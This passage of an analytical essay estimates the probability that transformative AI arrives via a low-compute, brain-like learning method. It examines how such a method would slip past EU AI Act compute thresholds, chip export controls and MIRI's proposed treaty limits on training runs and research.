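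### Why one disagreement dominates

Nearly four fifths of the total comes from the convinced reader's estimate, even though it has the least weight. Doubling the sceptic's estimate would raise the total only from 7.5% to 8.0%. Doubling the convinced reader's weight, and shrinking the other two weights in proportion, would raise the total to 13%. Cutting the convinced reader's weight to 5% would lower the total to under 4%.

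The convinced reader's four numbers are all high because they follow from one belief, that the brain runs a fairly simple and general learning algorithm that deep learning lacks. If so, there is a compact algorithm to find, training it should take about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and the existing neuroscience literature should help engineers fill in the details quickly. Language models would lack the essential part, so they would be unlikely to reach transformative AI first. If Beren Millidge is right that machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets, there may be no such algorithm left to find, and all four numbers should be lower.

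Evidence about the brain's algorithm would therefore improve the forecast much more than knowing whether development takes five years or seven. For example, a program that learned about the world as well as a mouse does, without gradient descent, would justify weighting the estimates very differently.

The 15% is a judgment, not the result of a calculation. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Their number is weak evidence about what the brain does, because many of them study language models simply because those exist and nobody can yet study the alternative. An estimate based only on how many people agree with Byrnes would give his view 5% at most.

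### Errors that change the answer

The four factors have to be multiplied together for each reader before the results are averaged across the three readers. Averaging each factor first gives weighted averages of 0.37, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.43, and their product is 3.2%, less than half the correct figure. That order treats the factors as independent, but each success makes the next more likely because it raises the weight on the convinced reader's view. If somebody found a sufficient method, that weight would rise from 15% to 28%, and if the method also needed little compute, it would rise to 50%.

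Some links between the factors work in the opposite direction. A reader might raise the first factor because language models will help search for new algorithms. Models good enough to help much would also bring deep learning closer to transformative AI, so the same reader should lower the fourth factor.

Another mistake is to count ordinary algorithmic progress twice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, which compounds to about 14 million-fold over fifteen years. A forecaster who has included this trend in a compute-anchored model can't also cite it as evidence that a new paradigm will make training require little computation. By the same estimate, even the transformer reduced the computation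 needed by only 7.2-fold, or about two years of the usual progress. A new method that reduced it 1,000-fold at once would equal a little over six years of that progress.

People also count new network designs as new paradigms. Lindy's Law gives a 62% chance of a successor to the transformer. Using that figure as the first factor would raise the sceptic's answer from 0.9% to 2.2% without any new evidence about methods outside deep learning.

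Savings in electricity cause a similar confusion. They don't reduce the computation that a learner needs, so they should leave the second factor unchanged.

### What a cheap method would do to compute thresholds

A probability of 7.5% is about one in thirteen, and even the sceptic's 1% would be high for an event with such large effects. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to halt the development of superintelligence, point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than one in ten. The possibility of transformative AI without large training runs matters particularly to governments because many of their rules for advanced AI apply only to such runs.

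The best-known example is the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, under which regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The survey *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime it examined depends on training compute.

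There are good reasons to use training compute as the measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that developers can estimate it before training starts and that outsiders can check it. It also tracks cost, so the rules fall on the richest companies. The researchers recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

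A method that needed little compute would remove all of these advantages. At 10^24 FLOP, a brain-like learner would use a tenth of the EU's threshold, and its developer might be a university group that no regulator was watching. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title, acknowledges that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and recommends thresholds only as an initial filter. It suggests that better algorithms might weaken the link between compute and risk gradually rather than abruptly. That is plausible for deep learning, but a new paradigm could break the link before regulators had time to revise the threshold.

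The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. European law's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't require deep learning, so a brain-like learner could qualify.

Designation may come late because it depends on somebody noticing what a model can do. By contrast, a company that expects to cross 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it, possibly before training has finished. The definition also excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to go from unimpressive to superhuman during that stage, perhaps before anyone outside the laboratory has used it.

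The Commission must also update the threshold as technology changes, but that may not help it catch low-compute methods. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were about to pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to revising it. Raising it would keep attention on the leading language models but leave a low-compute method even further below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's judgement that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

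Export controls have the same weakness. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to assemble a very large cluster. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics cards to train. If an Nvidia H100 card runs at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in practice, about 300 of them could complete 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. At 2025 prices, they would cost roughly $9 million. Memory requirements could raise the number above 1,000, but a country could still find that many among the chips it already has.

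Compute thresholds can still be useful. On the illustrative numbers, they measure the wrong thing in about one case in thirteen, and they might still catch the first version of a new method. Ryan Greenblatt expects that version to be very inefficient, and if it took 10^27 FLOP, it would use 100 times the EU's threshold.

### Campaigns aimed at language models

Byrnes thinks most efforts to delay or regulate advanced AI leave the more dangerous route open. In his view, progress towards a new paradigm comes from researchers who test toy models and publish the results. A campaign against giant language models gives them no reason to stop, and may even help them, because a researcher who wants to replace language models can tell campaigners that they are on the same side and present a more powerful kind of AI as more controllable, robust or interpretable. Byrnes thinks most such researchers sincerely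 believe this.

He expects that once the method is public, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train a superintelligence, and that knowing the location of every large data centre would help governments only slightly. He calls ten H100s "all-but-impossible to track or govern". He also thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate small experiments that the idea is hardly worth discussing. He recalls that American export restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop it from spreading, and that a court later struck them down.

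Byrnes is less sure what campaigners should do instead. He has no real answer to the reply he imagines from one of them, that people warned about some unspecified future AI for decades and hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about language models, which everyone could see.

MIRI proposes restricting research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. They accept that methods other than deep learning would probably need far less computation, and that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also gives better algorithms as a reason to restrict research.

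The table compares how the EU's rule and MIRI's proposal apply to training runs of different sizes. The last column uses the same assumed practical speed per card as before.

| Training run | EU presumption | MIRI's proposal | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP, Byrnes's 2025 guess | Does not apply | Needs approval | 5 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP, the lifetime anchor | Does not apply | Needs approval, at the limit | 5 years |
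| 10^25 FLOP | Does not apply, at the limit | Banned | 50 years |
| 10^27 FLOP, an inefficient first version | Applies | Banned | 5,000 years |

The limit on hardware would therefore be a serious obstacle to a method that needed a full human lifetime of computation, but almost no obstacle if Byrnes is right about how much computation is needed. The limit would also matter less as the method became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the five-year run would take less than seven months after two years.

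The treaty would also limit research. In the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article VIII would forbid research on subjects including AI "paradigms beyond machine learning" and training methods for consumer hardware. Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises those who break the rules. Scher and colleagues would add interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

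This answers Byrnes's complaint that campaigners overlook the alternatives, but not his doubt that anyone could enforce such a ban. The estimate of how many people have the skills fits today's leading AI research better than a search that might succeed in a neuroscience laboratory. A brain-like learner is arguably still machine learning, so the clause on other paradigms might not cover it. Inspectors would also have to recognise a dangerous idea while it still looked unimpressive. Barnett calls a far more efficient paradigm a speculative possibility, but says it would be almost impossible to reverse, because governments can't make researchers forget a published algorithm.

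A halt that covered only large training runs could make transformative AI more likely to arrive first by a low-compute route. If the halt raised the middle reader's fourth factor from 0.4 to 0.9, that reader's probability would rise from 3.2% to 7.2%, without counting the effect of any researchers moving from language models to the alternatives. The increase would be smaller if the first version of the new method needed a large training run, because the halt would forbid that too.
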